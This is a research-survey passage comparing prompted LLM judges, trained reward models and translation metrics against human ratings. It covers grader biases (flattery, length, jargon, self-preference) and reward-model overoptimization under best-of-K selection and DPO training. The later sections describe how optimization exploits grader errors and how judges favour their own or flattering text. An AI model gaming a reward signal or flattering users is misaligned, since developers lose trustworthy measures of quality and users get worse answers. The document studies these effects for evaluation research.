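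There is less reason to think that newer judges do better at predicting which chat answers people prefer. GPT-4o's 67.7% on PPE corresponds to a kappa of about 0.35, and none of the five prompted judges that Han and Kim tested in 2026 exceeded 0.30, though the comparison is rough because those judges could return ties. Longer reasoning helps a judge find a mistake in a proof, but it may do little to help it predict which of two good answers a person will prefer.

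## Does training on a task's own human ratings beat prompting a stronger model?

Training a grader on human ratings from the task helps a great deal when the new texts and their raters resemble those in the training data. A small trained model can then beat a prompted judge many times its size. When the language, the kind of text or the raters change, the advantage shrinks, and sometimes the prompted judge does better.

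### Stories on Reddit

Training beats prompting most clearly in creative writing. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories in reply to others' prompts. Each test item is a pair of stories for the same prompt, and the one with more upvotes counts as better. The training set has 43,827 pairs from before 2023, and the test set has 2,480 later pairs.

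Upvotes depend on more than quality, so the researchers filtered the data. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs whose totals differed by less than 25%. Earlier stories have more time to collect votes, so the researchers kept only pairs in which the more popular story appeared later. The longer story still had more upvotes in 65% of pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories came out ahead equally often.

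| Grader | Agreement with upvotes |
|---|---|
| Llama 8B, trained as a scalar reward model | 78% |
| Qwen 7B, trained to answer "A" or "B" | 78% |
| Generative reward model trained to write its reasoning first | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 71% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, prompted | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 58% |

Training raised Llama's agreement by 20 points, putting it five points above the best prompted judge. The researchers gave the judges a fair chance by trying several prompts for each model family, including some that asked which story would get more upvotes on Reddit, and keeping the one that did best on 500 training pairs. But all the judges date from 2025 or earlier, and five points isn't a large lead over a model of that age.

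Training the generative model to reason made it less accurate. It learned from explanations written by GPT-4.1 and ended up about as accurate as GPT-4.1, so it may have learned GPT-4.1's preferences along with its reasoning. The drop could therefore come from imitating another judge, and it doesn't show that reasoning itself is harmful.

The filtering mattered more than the amount of data. In tests with a 1-billion-parameter model, accuracy reached only 65% when the researchers ignored the order in which stories appeared, and 70% when they didn't balance the lengths, although these training sets were much larger (395,000 and 1.03 million pairs). But some of the gain must come from the test pairs having gone through the same filters as the best training set, since a learned preference for long stories doesn't help on a test with balanced lengths.

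### The same model away from Reddit

Fein and colleagues tested whether the Llama reward model had learned about good writing in general or only patterns specific to Reddit. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts and scored the stories with the reward model. Between 10 and 13 crowdworkers then compared the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring story for each prompt. They chose the highest-scoring story 56.4% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. The researchers count this as validation, but the result is weak because the best and worst of 64 stories should be easy to tell apart if the scores track quality well.

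The model did even worse on five other tests of writing quality, which consist mostly of edited drafts and text by language models. Its accuracy was 67% on one and between 47% and 54% on the other four. The researchers also looked for features that predict which Reddit story wins. The strongest predictor was first-person narration that stays close to the narrator, and stories that used it were less likely to win. Readers outside the forum may not share that preference.

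*WritingPreferenceBench* (2025) appears to contradict LitBench. On its 1,800 pairs of English and Chinese texts in eight genres, scalar reward models picked the text people preferred only 52.7% of the time on average. Prompted judges were hardly better, at 53.9%.

Differences in the training and test data can account for this. LitBench's scalar model was trained on tens of thousands of pairs from the forum it was tested on, while WritingPreferenceBench's scalar models were general-purpose reward models not trained on its raters' choices. WritingPreferenceBench also matches the two texts in each pair for correctness, factual accuracy and length. General reward models are best at detecting differences in these qualities, and the differences that remain are mostly a matter of taste. LitBench balances length over the whole test set, but its amateur writers still differ in skill. A generative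 reward model that reasons before its verdict reached 81.8% on WritingPreferenceBench, the opposite of what happened on LitBench. Neither scalar nor generative reward models are reliably better for creative writing, and a scalar model's 78% on one set of stories is weak evidence of how it will do on another.

### Summaries and their articles

Whether an article supports everything in its summary is a question with a more definite answer. This is called attribution in SEAHORSE, a collection of more than 100,000 human judgments of summaries in several languages. Gehrmann gave language models the human raters' instructions and asked for a yes or no on each of 7,793 summaries. The paper presents the experiment as a test of reward models, but the graders were general language models with a prompt, as in the paper's translation experiment.

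The best prompted model reached a Pearson correlation of 0.50 with the human answers. SEAHORSE's own version of mT5, an older multilingual model, was trained on the same collection and reached 0.59. The prompted models included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so weak judges alone don't explain the gap.

However, part of the gap may come from the form of the answers. The judges could only answer yes or no, while a trained metric of this kind usually outputs a probability. Suppose people consider half of all summaries supported, and a grader gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 equally often, each of them exactly right. Its probabilities correlate at 0.58 with the human answers. If the grader has to round them to yes or no, it is right 75% of the time and the correlation falls to 0.50, even though its underlying estimates haven't changed. This invented example produces almost the same gap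 as the real comparison. Using the judges' verdict probabilities would have made the test fairer.

The other doubt concerns the human answers. Two raters agree with each other 73% of the time, and the best prompted judge agreed with them 73.9% of the time, so it predicted a rater's answer about as well as another rater would. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other on 89% of the summaries. Gehrmann suggests that one reason for the judges' lower scores may be annotation artifacts, which here would be habits of these particular raters, such as rejecting summaries with a certain kind of wording. A model trained on the raters' answers can learn these habits, but a prompted judge is given only the instructions. All the models also did worst on English, usually their strongest language, which suggests that the problem is more with the labels than with the models.

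The trained metric is the better choice for predicting what SEAHORSE's raters would say, but this test doesn't show which grader is more often right about whether a summary is supported.

### An old translation metric against larger models

Translation has the longest record of human ratings, and metrics trained on those ratings led the field for years. Gehrmann tested one such metric, the reference-free CometKiwi from 2022, on pairs of translations that people had rated almost equally. The table shows how often each grader picked the higher-rated translation.

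| Direction | CometKiwi | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 86 | 80 | 79 |
| English to German | 68 | 61 | 69 |
| Chinese to English | 59 | 77 | 76 |
| German to English | 59 | 71 | 62 |
| Average | 68 | 72 | 72 |

CometKiwi beat GPT-4o in both directions out of English, which is impressive for a model far smaller than the other two. But it lost clearly in both directions into English, and its average is the lowest of the three. The benchmark's creators had tested only general language models and reward models, and they concluded that harder translations called for more sophisticated methods. The table supports Gehrmann's point that CometKiwi, a three-year-old metric, already did well on some of those translations, but it doesn't show that CometKiwi was better overall.

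### The 2025 translation competition

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a much broader test, a yearly competition for translation graders. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 graders on 16 language pairs, many of them new, with output from about 20 translation systems for each pair. The texts were paragraphs instead of sentences, and the organizers chose them to be difficult.

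For systems, the organizers used a version of pairwise accuracy that accounts for how statistically certain each ranking is. A grader with no information gets about 0.5. For segments (the paragraphs), they measured how often a grader orders two translations of the same source as people did, with credit for matching ties. The table shows both scores averaged over the 14 language pairs that had references.

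| Grader | How it works | Systems | Segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | prompted | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | prompted reasoning model (o3), with reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | prompted | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA-v2 | prompted GPT-4.1 mini, ten ratings combined | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| YiSi-1 | similarity of meaning to reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | letter sequences shared with reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
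| MetricX-25-Ref | trained, with reference | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| COMET-22 | trained, with reference | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| CometKiwi | trained, no reference | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| UvA-MT | likelihood score | 0.466 | 0.464 |

Prompted judges were much better than trained metrics at ranking systems. GPT-4.1 scored far above every trained metric in the table, even though it had no training for the task and was given no examples or reference.

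When scoring individual segments, the trained metrics COMET-22 and MetricX-25-Ref beat GPT-4.1 and are far ahead of Claude 4. But GEMBA-v2 nearly matches them with a smaller model than GPT-4.1 and no reference. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reports that GEMBA-v2 rates each segment ten times and combines the results to reduce random variation. Combining ratings also breaks ties, and ties probably explain some of the poor results for GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.

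The metrics that graded segments best were not trained on human ratings. chrF only counts letter sequences that a translation shares with the reference, yet it did better than metrics trained on many years of human judgments. Lavie and colleagues call this surprising and don't have a full explanation. They show that overlap and similarity metrics depend on good references. These metrics scored about 0.15 lower on ranking systems in language pairs where people ranked the reference low than in pairs where people ranked it first.

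UvA-MT is a rare recent test of a likelihood score. The score comes from a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model trained, without human ratings, to align the probabilities of translations with their estimated quality. It came last at the system level among the graders in the table. The same model also competed as a translation system, so it graded its own output along with everyone else's, and a likelihood score is least trustworthy when a model grades its own output.

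### Why the trained metrics fell behind

*MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) describes MetricX-25, a version of Gemma 3 that Google trained on WMT's ratings from 2015 to 2023. The 2025 competition no longer matched that training data. It used a newer rating method for most language pairs, and it included longer texts and languages that earlier competitions hadn't covered. Lavie and colleagues write that trained metrics do worse in unfamiliar domains and tend to follow the average quality of each language in their training data. Such metrics are likely to mark down a good translation because translations into that language are usually bad.

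Trained metrics can also struggle with new kinds of mistakes. Some systems translated into Serbian with the Latin alphabet when the task required Cyrillic, and people rated the results close to zero. The organizers measured how well each grader found such failures with F1, which combines the share of failures found with the share of flags that were correct. GPT-4.1 reached 74%, MetricX-25-Ref 51% and COMET-22 42%, while a second human rater reached 86%. But prompted judges weren't always better. On translations into Bhojpuri, an Indian language, where some systems mixed in other languages, CometKiwi reached 58% and GPT-4.1 only 39%.

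CometKiwi's result for systems looks especially bad compared with that of Sentinel-cand, a control that the organizers included. Sentinel-cand is trained to rate a translation without seeing the source or a reference, so it can't check whether the translation is accurate. It still scored higher than CometKiwi on both systems (0.572) and segments (0.494).

The competition was also somewhat unfair to trained metrics, because some of the translation systems had been trained with such metrics, which then gave them inflated scores. When the organizers excluded these systems, COMET-22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770 and MetricX-25-Ref from 0.727 to 0.749, while GPT-4.1 fell to 0.840. This halved COMET-22's gap to GPT-4.1.

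Trained metrics also differ widely from one another. *In the Blind* (2026) compared three of them on translations from 37 systems in the same competition. When ranking the systems, MetricX had an average Kendall correlation with human judgments of 0.29, compared with 0.17 for CometKiwi and 0.12 for xCOMET, which also marks errors. Among each text's best translations, MetricX still had a Pearson correlation of 0.495 with human ratings, while CometKiwi's fell to 0.071. A result for one trained metric is therefore weak evidence about another, even if both were trained on WMT data.

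### Newer judges and better prompts

*Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) indirectly tested whether the judges' lead grows as language models improve, using 300 English texts, each with two Russian translations. Professional linguists marked the errors, and a grader was right if it preferred the translation with the better error score. The table compares two GPT models using the same five prompts, most of them based on the instructions given to human raters.

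| Prompt | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-MQM | 60.7 | 58.7 |
| GEMBA-ESA | 60.7 | 57.3 |
| Adapted MQM guidelines | 63.0 | 60.0 |
| Adapted ESA guidelines | 59.3 | 53.7 |
| UMB-v5 | 55.0 | 57.3 |

GPT-5.4, the newer model, did worse with four of the five prompts. With only 300 pairs, each figure could easily be off by three points, so this isn't evidence that it is a worse judge, but the results show no improvement either. The largest version of xCOMET, a trained metric first released in 2023, scored 58.3, about the same as the judges. One expert agreed with another 75.3% of the time.

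The prompt mattered more than the model's age. Popov and colleagues built a grader called ORBIT from the design choices that had worked best in their experiments. It scored 67.0 with a single call to GPT-5.4, and 69.3 when another model merged the error lists of three judges. Bilingual raters without training in translation did about as well, scoring 65.0 or 68.0 depending on how they saw the texts. The researchers chose ORBIT's design using these same translations, which gives it an advantage over the other prompts. However, they report that several of the design principles also held for five other language pairs.

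One design choice was to include examples of translations with errors marked by people. Adding examples from an expert's earlier annotations to one of the GPT-5.2 prompts raised its ranking accuracy from 56.7 to 61.6. For finding the errors themselves, the benefit depended on the quality of the examples. GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with annotations from the WMT competition than with no examples, but it did better with a small set that several linguists had agreed on, which covers only eight source texts with 12 translations each. A prompted judge can therefore use a task's human ratings too, and it needs far fewer of them than a trained metric does.

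The 2026 competition made it harder to rely on old training data because it introduced languages such as Kazakh, Ladin and Northern Sámi, and another rating method in which people see several translations of a text together (WMT, 2026). In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) entered GPT-5.4, prompted to give a score without listing errors. They discarded every prompt that did not beat CometKiwi and xCOMET at separating good translations from bad ones on data from earlier years, and the version they chose uses no reasoning.

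Kim and colleagues entered FACET, which prompts GPT-4.1 mini separately about accuracy, fluency and consistent use of names. Both teams described their graders before the human ratings came out, which makes FACET's results hard to interpret. FACET ranked human-corrected machine translations above every system, but placed translations that people had written from scratch in the middle of the ranking. The corrected versions may be more polished, or FACET may be biased against freer translations. Kim and colleagues point out that only human ratings can settle which explanation is right.

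### Combining graders with eighty ratings

Most developers don't have 43,827 rated pairs, or even the experts to annotate a hundred translations carefully. They might have a few dozen thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. In *AutoMetrics*, Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how best to use so few ratings. They assembled 48 existing graders, from word overlap to open reward models, and compared the best one for each task with prompted judges. They also trained a small language model directly on each task's ratings. The table shows Kendall correlations with human ratings on three of their five tasks.

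| Grader | Chat answers (HelpSteer2) | Product descriptions | Travel plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best existing grader | 0.327 | 0.193 | 0.074 |
| Small model trained on the ratings | 0.039 | 0.054 | 0.223 |
| GPT-4o mini, prompted | 0.259 | 0.161 | 0.199 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 0.334 | 0.272 | 0.276 |
| AutoMetrics with GPT-4o mini | 0.324 | 0.334 | −0.034 |
| AutoMetrics with Qwen3-32B | 0.342 | 0.382 | 0.365 |

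On chat answers, the best existing grader did about as well as the stronger judge. It was probably a reward model, since the collection includes graders designed for this kind of data, but the results table doesn't list its name. Nobody had designed a grader for travel plans, and the best existing grader was nearly useless on them. A model trained on the ratings had correlations close to zero on chat answers and product descriptions. Its correlation of 0.223 on travel plans is too uncertain to mean much, because that dataset has only 72 plans and the result varied greatly between runs.

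AutoMetrics uses the ratings to choose and weight graders instead of training one. A language model first writes about 17 new judge prompts for the task, some for single criteria and some for full rubrics. A search then selects the 30 most relevant graders from these prompts and the existing collection. Each grader scores every rated text, and the software puts the scores on a common scale by subtracting that grader's mean and dividing by its spread.

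The weights come from partial least squares, a form of regression. It looks for the weighted sum of the graders' scores that has the largest covariance with the human ratings, when the squares of the weights add up to 1. In the simple version used here, each grader's weight is proportional to its own correlation with the ratings. If three graders have correlations of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, dividing by √(0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.51 gives weights of 0.78, 0.59 and 0.20. For a text with scaled scores of 1, 0.5 and −1, the combined score is

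0.78 × 1 + 0.59 × 0.5 + 0.20 × (−1) = 0.88

The last step multiplies this by a constant to match the scale of the human ratings. The software then keeps the five graders with the largest weights and repeats the calculation with only those. It also drops any newly written judge with a negative weight, because a higher score from a judge is supposed to mean a better text.

This works with few ratings because it estimates only one correlation for each grader. Ordinary regression would estimate all 30 weights jointly. When many graders measure nearly the same thing, it can fit noise by giving one a large positive weight and another a large negative weight. In tests on three datasets, adding ratings beyond about 80 did not help.

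With fewer ratings, chance becomes a serious problem. A grader unrelated to the ratings will still typically show a correlation of around 0.11 in either direction with 80 ratings, and 0.16 with 37, the number available for training on travel plans. Among 30 unrelated graders, the highest correlation would be expected to be about 0.23 with 80 ratings and 0.34 with 37, which is as high as the correlations of graders that work.

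On the travel-planning data used for tuning, AutoMetrics did better with only its newly written judges (0.433) than with the existing graders included (0.329), probably because some of the existing graders had matched the ratings by luck. Ryan and colleagues therefore leave out the existing graders by default when a user has fewer than 80 ratings. They also found that a combination built with one language model agreed less with people when they ran it with another, so the weights have to be fitted again whenever the judge changes.

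## Which errors do the graders share, and what happens when their scores are optimized?

Combining graders, as AutoMetrics does, cancels only the errors that differ between graders, and many don't. Reward models and prompted judges learn from similar human choices, and developers often use judges to label training data for reward models, so both tend to reward the same superficial features.

### Length, lists and jargon

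*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured five such features one at a time. A language model rewrote an answer to add a feature, such as a numbered list, and then rewrote the result to remove it, so both versions had been rewritten and differed mainly in that feature. People compared 100 pairs for each feature, with three votes per pair. The graders were four reward models trained on the same early Skywork dataset and three prompted judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

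The reward models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs on average. They did worst on jargon and vagueness, where they disagreed more than half the time. The judges disagreed most on length and vagueness. Lists were the least harmful feature. Graders chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but this is a smaller bias than it appears because people liked the lists about as much as the reward models did.

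The training data explains part of this. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs where only one answer contained jargon, that answer was preferred 54.4% of the time. The corresponding figure for lists was 65.5%. A reward model that learned the jargon preference exactly would give jargon a bonus of only ln(0.544 / 0.456) = 0.18 points, but even this small bonus decides every comparison between answers that differ in nothing else. The test counts which version wins but not by how much, so it is better evidence that a bias exists than of how often the bias would change a verdict between two ordinary answers.

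Gehrmann's survey adds a preference for confident-sounding answers to the list. Asking a judge to explain its scores doesn't reliably stop style from affecting them. In *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) read the critiques used to revise more than 100 answers. They found cases where judges gave high scores to answers that were easy to follow but contained real mistakes, and others where judges complained about minor points of style in entirely correct answers.

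### Agreement with the user, and order

Prompted judges favored flattering answers far more often than people or reward models did. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested them on questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. People chose the answer that flattered the user about half the time, while the judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. The reward models chose it slightly less often than people did, but they still disagreed with people about which answer was better in 40.6% of the individual pairs.

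Order of presentation affects only graders that compare two answers at once, so scalar reward models and likelihood scores avoid it. For pairwise graders, running each comparison in both orders doubles the number of calls.

### Preference for a model's own text

Liu and colleagues found an early sign of this bias when their GPT-4 judge scored GPT-3.5's summaries above human-written ones that people had preferred. But the people barely agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07), which weakens this evidence because a summary that one of them preferred may not have been better.

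*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) tests more directly whether models favor their own text. On a scale where 0.5 is neutral, GPT-4's preference for its own summaries was 0.715 against human-written ones and 0.602 against GPT-3.5's. GPT-3.5's preference for its own summaries over human-written ones was only 0.518. After it was trained on 500 examples to recognize its own summaries, its score rose to 0.671 on summaries from a different dataset. Training it to judge length or readability instead had a much smaller effect (0.541 and 0.568), which suggests that recognizing a text as its own makes a model favor it.

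The best-known figure comes from *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024), which used Chatbot Arena votes on pairs that included one of the judge's own answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. The difference, 0.520, is the paper's measure of bias.

A judge with no bias could get nearly the same score. Suppose GPT-4's answer really is better in 900 of 1,000 pairs, and each voter picks the better answer 90% of the time. GPT-4 then gets 820 votes, of which 810 are correct, and the other models get 180, of which 90 are correct. A perfect judge would agree with 810 of the 820 votes for GPT-4 (98.8%) but only 90 of the other 180 (50%), for a bias score of 0.49. The real data was at least as lopsided, with 1,960 votes for GPT-4 and 278 against. So the 0.520 could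 come from self-preference, from GPT-4 usually being better, or from both. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) makes a similar criticism of methods that compare a judge's scores for its own answers with its scores for others'. It instead subtracts a trusted "gold" judgment of each answer from the judge's score.

Wataoka and colleagues also looked for a cause of self-preference. Most of the open models they tested favored low-perplexity text more strongly than people did, and this preference was about equally strong whether or not the model had written the text. Self-preference might then be a side effect of favoring probable text, since a model usually assigns high probability to its own answers. The researchers couldn't test this on GPT-4 because OpenAI didn't provide the probabilities.

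### Newer tests with checkable answers

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided noisy votes by using requirements that a program can check, such as whether code passes a test. Twelve models wrote answers and judged everyone's. For each judge, the researchers computed

self-preference ratio = false passes on its own answers / false passes on unrelated models' answers

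where both terms are rates, meaning the share of failed requirements that the judge marks as met. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

On coding problems, most judges had ratios significantly above 1, and GPT-5's was 20. GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly, so it made few such errors on anyone's code, and a ratio of two small rates can be very large. Strong models also make subtler mistakes, which are harder for any judge to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared only answers of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of four groups. But on IFEval, which tests how well models follow precise instructions, only two of the twelve judges had a ratio significantly above 1.

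On HealthBench, judges check medical answers against criteria written by people. There was no objective truth here, so the researchers compared each judge with the majority vote of five judges from different families. Relative to how it treated other models, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points out of 100, and the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9. Llama 4 Maverick gave itself none, so self-preference isn't universal, but a few points can easily decide the order of the leading models.

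Probable wording explains only part of self-preference. Among the texts to which each judge assigned the highest probability, the average ratio was still 1.48 on code, but only 1.03 on HealthBench and 0.94 on IFEval. Recognition mattered more on code, where the ratio was 1.88 for answers the judge identified as its own and 0.72 for its other answers. Self-preference was also much stronger when judges compared two answers than when they checked one at a time.

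More reasoning effort didn't reduce the bias, but a majority vote of five judges cut the ratio on GPT-5's own code from 20 to 4.2. Some bias remained because the judges share errors. On tests that every model's code had failed, the judges agreed with one another more than chance would predict, so they were passing the same bad code.

Likelihood scores are even more prone to favor text from their own model, since the grade is the text's probability under that model. When He and colleagues built versions of BARTScore on BART and T5, each strongly favored summaries from systems with its own backbone. The bias was weaker when the score used a reference. Small GPT-2 models also gave better perplexities to text from GPT-2 models of their own size than to text from larger ones. *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (2023) examines the same bias in BARTScore, T5Score and GPTScore and warns that the higher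 scores need not mean better text.

A scalar reward model generates no text, but it could still favor text from the models that wrote or labeled its training answers. Pombal and colleagues leave reward models to future work.

### Correcting for length and style

An evaluator can remove a known bias from the grader or from the results. To remove it from the grader, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, and added the feature to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward models further on a mix of these pairs and ordinary ones, so that the models would learn that the feature doesn't make an answer better. The table shows how the models' disagreement with people changed.

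| Feature | Change in disagreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

The average fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores hardly changed. But the method made the models worse on the two features they had not overvalued. A developer therefore needs human judgments on each feature before deciding to penalize it.

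The other option leaves the grader alone and adjusts the ranking of systems. Chatbot Arena does this with its human votes by adding style to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred) = sigmoid(strength of A − strength of B + β × (style of A − style of B))

Style here could be the answer's length or amount of formatting. The fit estimates β along with the strengths, so if long answers win regardless of which system wrote them, β accounts for that advantage and the strengths no longer include it. The same calculation works on the verdicts of a judge or a reward model. It can also overcorrect. If a system's answers are longer because they are more complete, the system loses credit for some of that completeness.

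### Picking the best of many answers

A bias that rarely affects a comparison of two ordinary answers can dominate the result when someone searches for the highest score. The simplest search is best-of-K, which generates K answers to a prompt and keeps the one the grader scores highest.

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct and a reward model gives each of them 1 point. It gives most wrong answers 0, but 5% of all answers are wrong in a way that it mistakes for excellence, and these get 2 points. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, this reward model picks the correct one 87.5% of the time, which would beat every grader in the PPE results on correctness. Here is how often best-of-K returns a correct answer:

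| K | Average score of the chosen answer | Chosen answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 60% |
| 3 | 1.10 | 81% |
| 8 | 1.34 | 66% |
| 32 | 1.81 | 19% |

The score keeps rising while the true quality rises and then collapses. With 32 answers, there is an 81% chance that at least one has the flaw, and one is enough. (All these numbers are invented.)

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this effect systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Since asking people about every answer would have cost too much, they let one large reward model stand in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimized answers against the smaller ones, and tracked the large one's score. For best-of-K, the true score followed a simple curve:

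true score = d × (α − β × d)

where d measures how far the selection has moved from the model's ordinary answers, and α and β depend on the reward model. It is the square root of ln K − (K − 1)/K, so it is 0.80 for K = 4 and 1.58 for K = 32. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls after that. Larger reward models, trained on more data, let the true score climb higher before it fell.

Frick and colleagues repeated the test in PPE with existing reward models and answers whose correctness a program could check. They sampled 32 answers per prompt and computed how often the top-scored of K answers was correct, for every K from 1 to 32. The table shows the results on answers by Claude 3 Haiku, averaged over five benchmarks.

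| Reward model | Highest point on the curve | At K = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 0.633 | 0.605 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 0.620 | 0.592 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 0.565 | 0.462 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 0.565 | 0.485 |
| Always choose the longest answer | 0.467 | 0.355 |

A drop of 0.03 is hard to interpret, because the highest point on a noisy curve is always at least as high as the last one. A drop of 0.10 is less likely to be noise. Coding is a likely cause of InternLM2-7B's drop. The model picked the correct program in only 44% of coding pairs, and when a grader does worse than chance, giving it more answers to choose from makes the result worse. Nemotron also showed a drop, despite having 340 billion parameters.

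None of this requires training a model. A developer who tries 32 versions of a prompt and keeps the one a judge scores highest is also running best-of-32, and the winning score will be too high for the same reason.

### Judges and reward models as selectors

Zhou and colleagues tested which kind of grader selects better in a benchmark called JETTS. The judges in it are language models trained specifically to grade, so they are closer to generative reward models than to prompted judges. Each grader chose among ten answers to problems in mathematics, coding and following instructions. One of the ten was the greedy answer, which a model produces by always taking the most probable next token. The score is

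helpfulness = (chosen − greedy) / (best possible − greedy)

If greedy answers are right 60% of the time, the grader's choices 63% and perfect selection 80%, the grader's choices add 3 of a possible 20 percentage points, so its helpfulness is 3/20, or 0.15. A negative score means the developer would have done better to use the greedy answer.

| Grader | Helpfulness |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.177 |
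| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 |
| Best scalar reward model | 0.113 |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.039 |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.035 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | −0.107 |
| Random choice | −0.193 |

The best judges beat the best reward model, but they had 70 billion parameters, and none of the three reward models had more than 27 billion. Judges with 8 billion parameters did much worse than the best reward model. Judges also needed 45 comparisons to rank ten answers, while a reward model needs only ten scores. When the judges instead rated answers one at a time from 1 to 5, they were so lenient that some gave all ten the same high mark, and their choices became much less useful.

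Even the best scores are far from 1, and results vary widely between tasks. Most graders made results worse on coding. On two sets of mathematics problems, no judge reliably beat a majority vote over the final answers. For instruction following, the judges' comparisons improved results on AlpacaEval but not on IFEval. GPT-4 Turbo judges AlpacaEval responses, while a program checks IFEval responses, so part of the apparent benefit may be one judge agreeing with another about style.

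The judges did worse when they had to guide an answer as the model wrote it. A process reward model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.195 on this task, while the best judge scored 0.138. On average, no judge's written critiques led to revised answers that beat both the greedy answer and one simply chosen from ten.

JETTS also separates graders that score similarly on RewardBench, where the two Skywork-Critic models are only about four points apart. Many of RewardBench's pairs contain answers from two different models, so a grader can often pick the better answer by its style, whereas all ten answers in JETTS come from the same model.

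### Do benchmark scores predict training results?

Frick and colleagues also tested reward models in their main use, training other models. They had nine popular reward models each score 16 answers by Llama 3.1 8B to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, they labeled the top-scored answer as chosen and a randomly drawn lower-ranked answer as rejected. They then trained a copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes chosen answers more probable relative to rejected ones. They put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena and collected 12,190 votes.

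| Reward model used in training | Arena score |
|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 |
| None (the original Llama) | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 |

Each score is uncertain by about 10 points, so four of the nine reward models produced no detectable improvement, although all nine were well regarded. The best produced a gain of 38 points, enough to win about 55% of comparisons with the original. The gain was 32 points after a correction for length and formatting, so most of it did not come from changes in either.

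RewardBench scores correlated negatively with these results, so a lead of a point or two at the top of RewardBench was no reason to choose one reward model over another. RewardBench could still be useful for telling a good reward model from a bad one, because Frick and colleagues picked their nine reward models partly for doing well on it, and a test often stops predicting anything among its top scorers.

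The best predictor of the Arena results was a reward model's accuracy on single human votes, which contributed to an overall correlation of 0.77. A reward model's score in its worst category predicted these results better than its average score, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a model in training can exploit any area where its reward model is weak. A reward model's ability to rank whole systems barely predicted the results. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B was the best at ranking the 20 chat systems but among the worst for training.

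Nine reward models are very few for such conclusions. The researchers computed dozens of correlations, and with nine data points a correlation must exceed about 0.67 to be significant even if it is the only one tested. Some models also don't fit the pattern. The OffsetBias model matched voters less often than the longer-answer rule did, yet it came fourth. InternLM2-7B came third despite its steep drop in the best-of-K test. That may be because DPO, as used here, learns from a fixed set of answers. Other methods generate new answers throughout training, which creates more chances for training to exploit the reward model's weaknesses.

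### Keeping training and evaluation apart

A model trained against a reward model will usually score higher on it. Some of the increase is real improvement and some comes from exploiting the reward model's errors. Its score doesn't separate the two, because it gives high scores to outputs that exploit those errors. So its scores aren't a fair way to compare that model with others. A similar reward model is little better, since reward models with the same training data tend to make the same errors. In the 2025 translation competition, learned metrics overrated the systems that developers had trained with such metrics.

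Gehrmann wants research on metrics and reward models to merge much of its work, but recommends that the two fields share methods and data practices without using one kind of model to replace the other. The reason is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A grader can be accurate on typical text and still misjudge rare kinds of text, and optimizing for its scores favors the text it misjudges. A second worry is that if everyone trained and tested with the same few graders, developers would all optimize for the same flaws.

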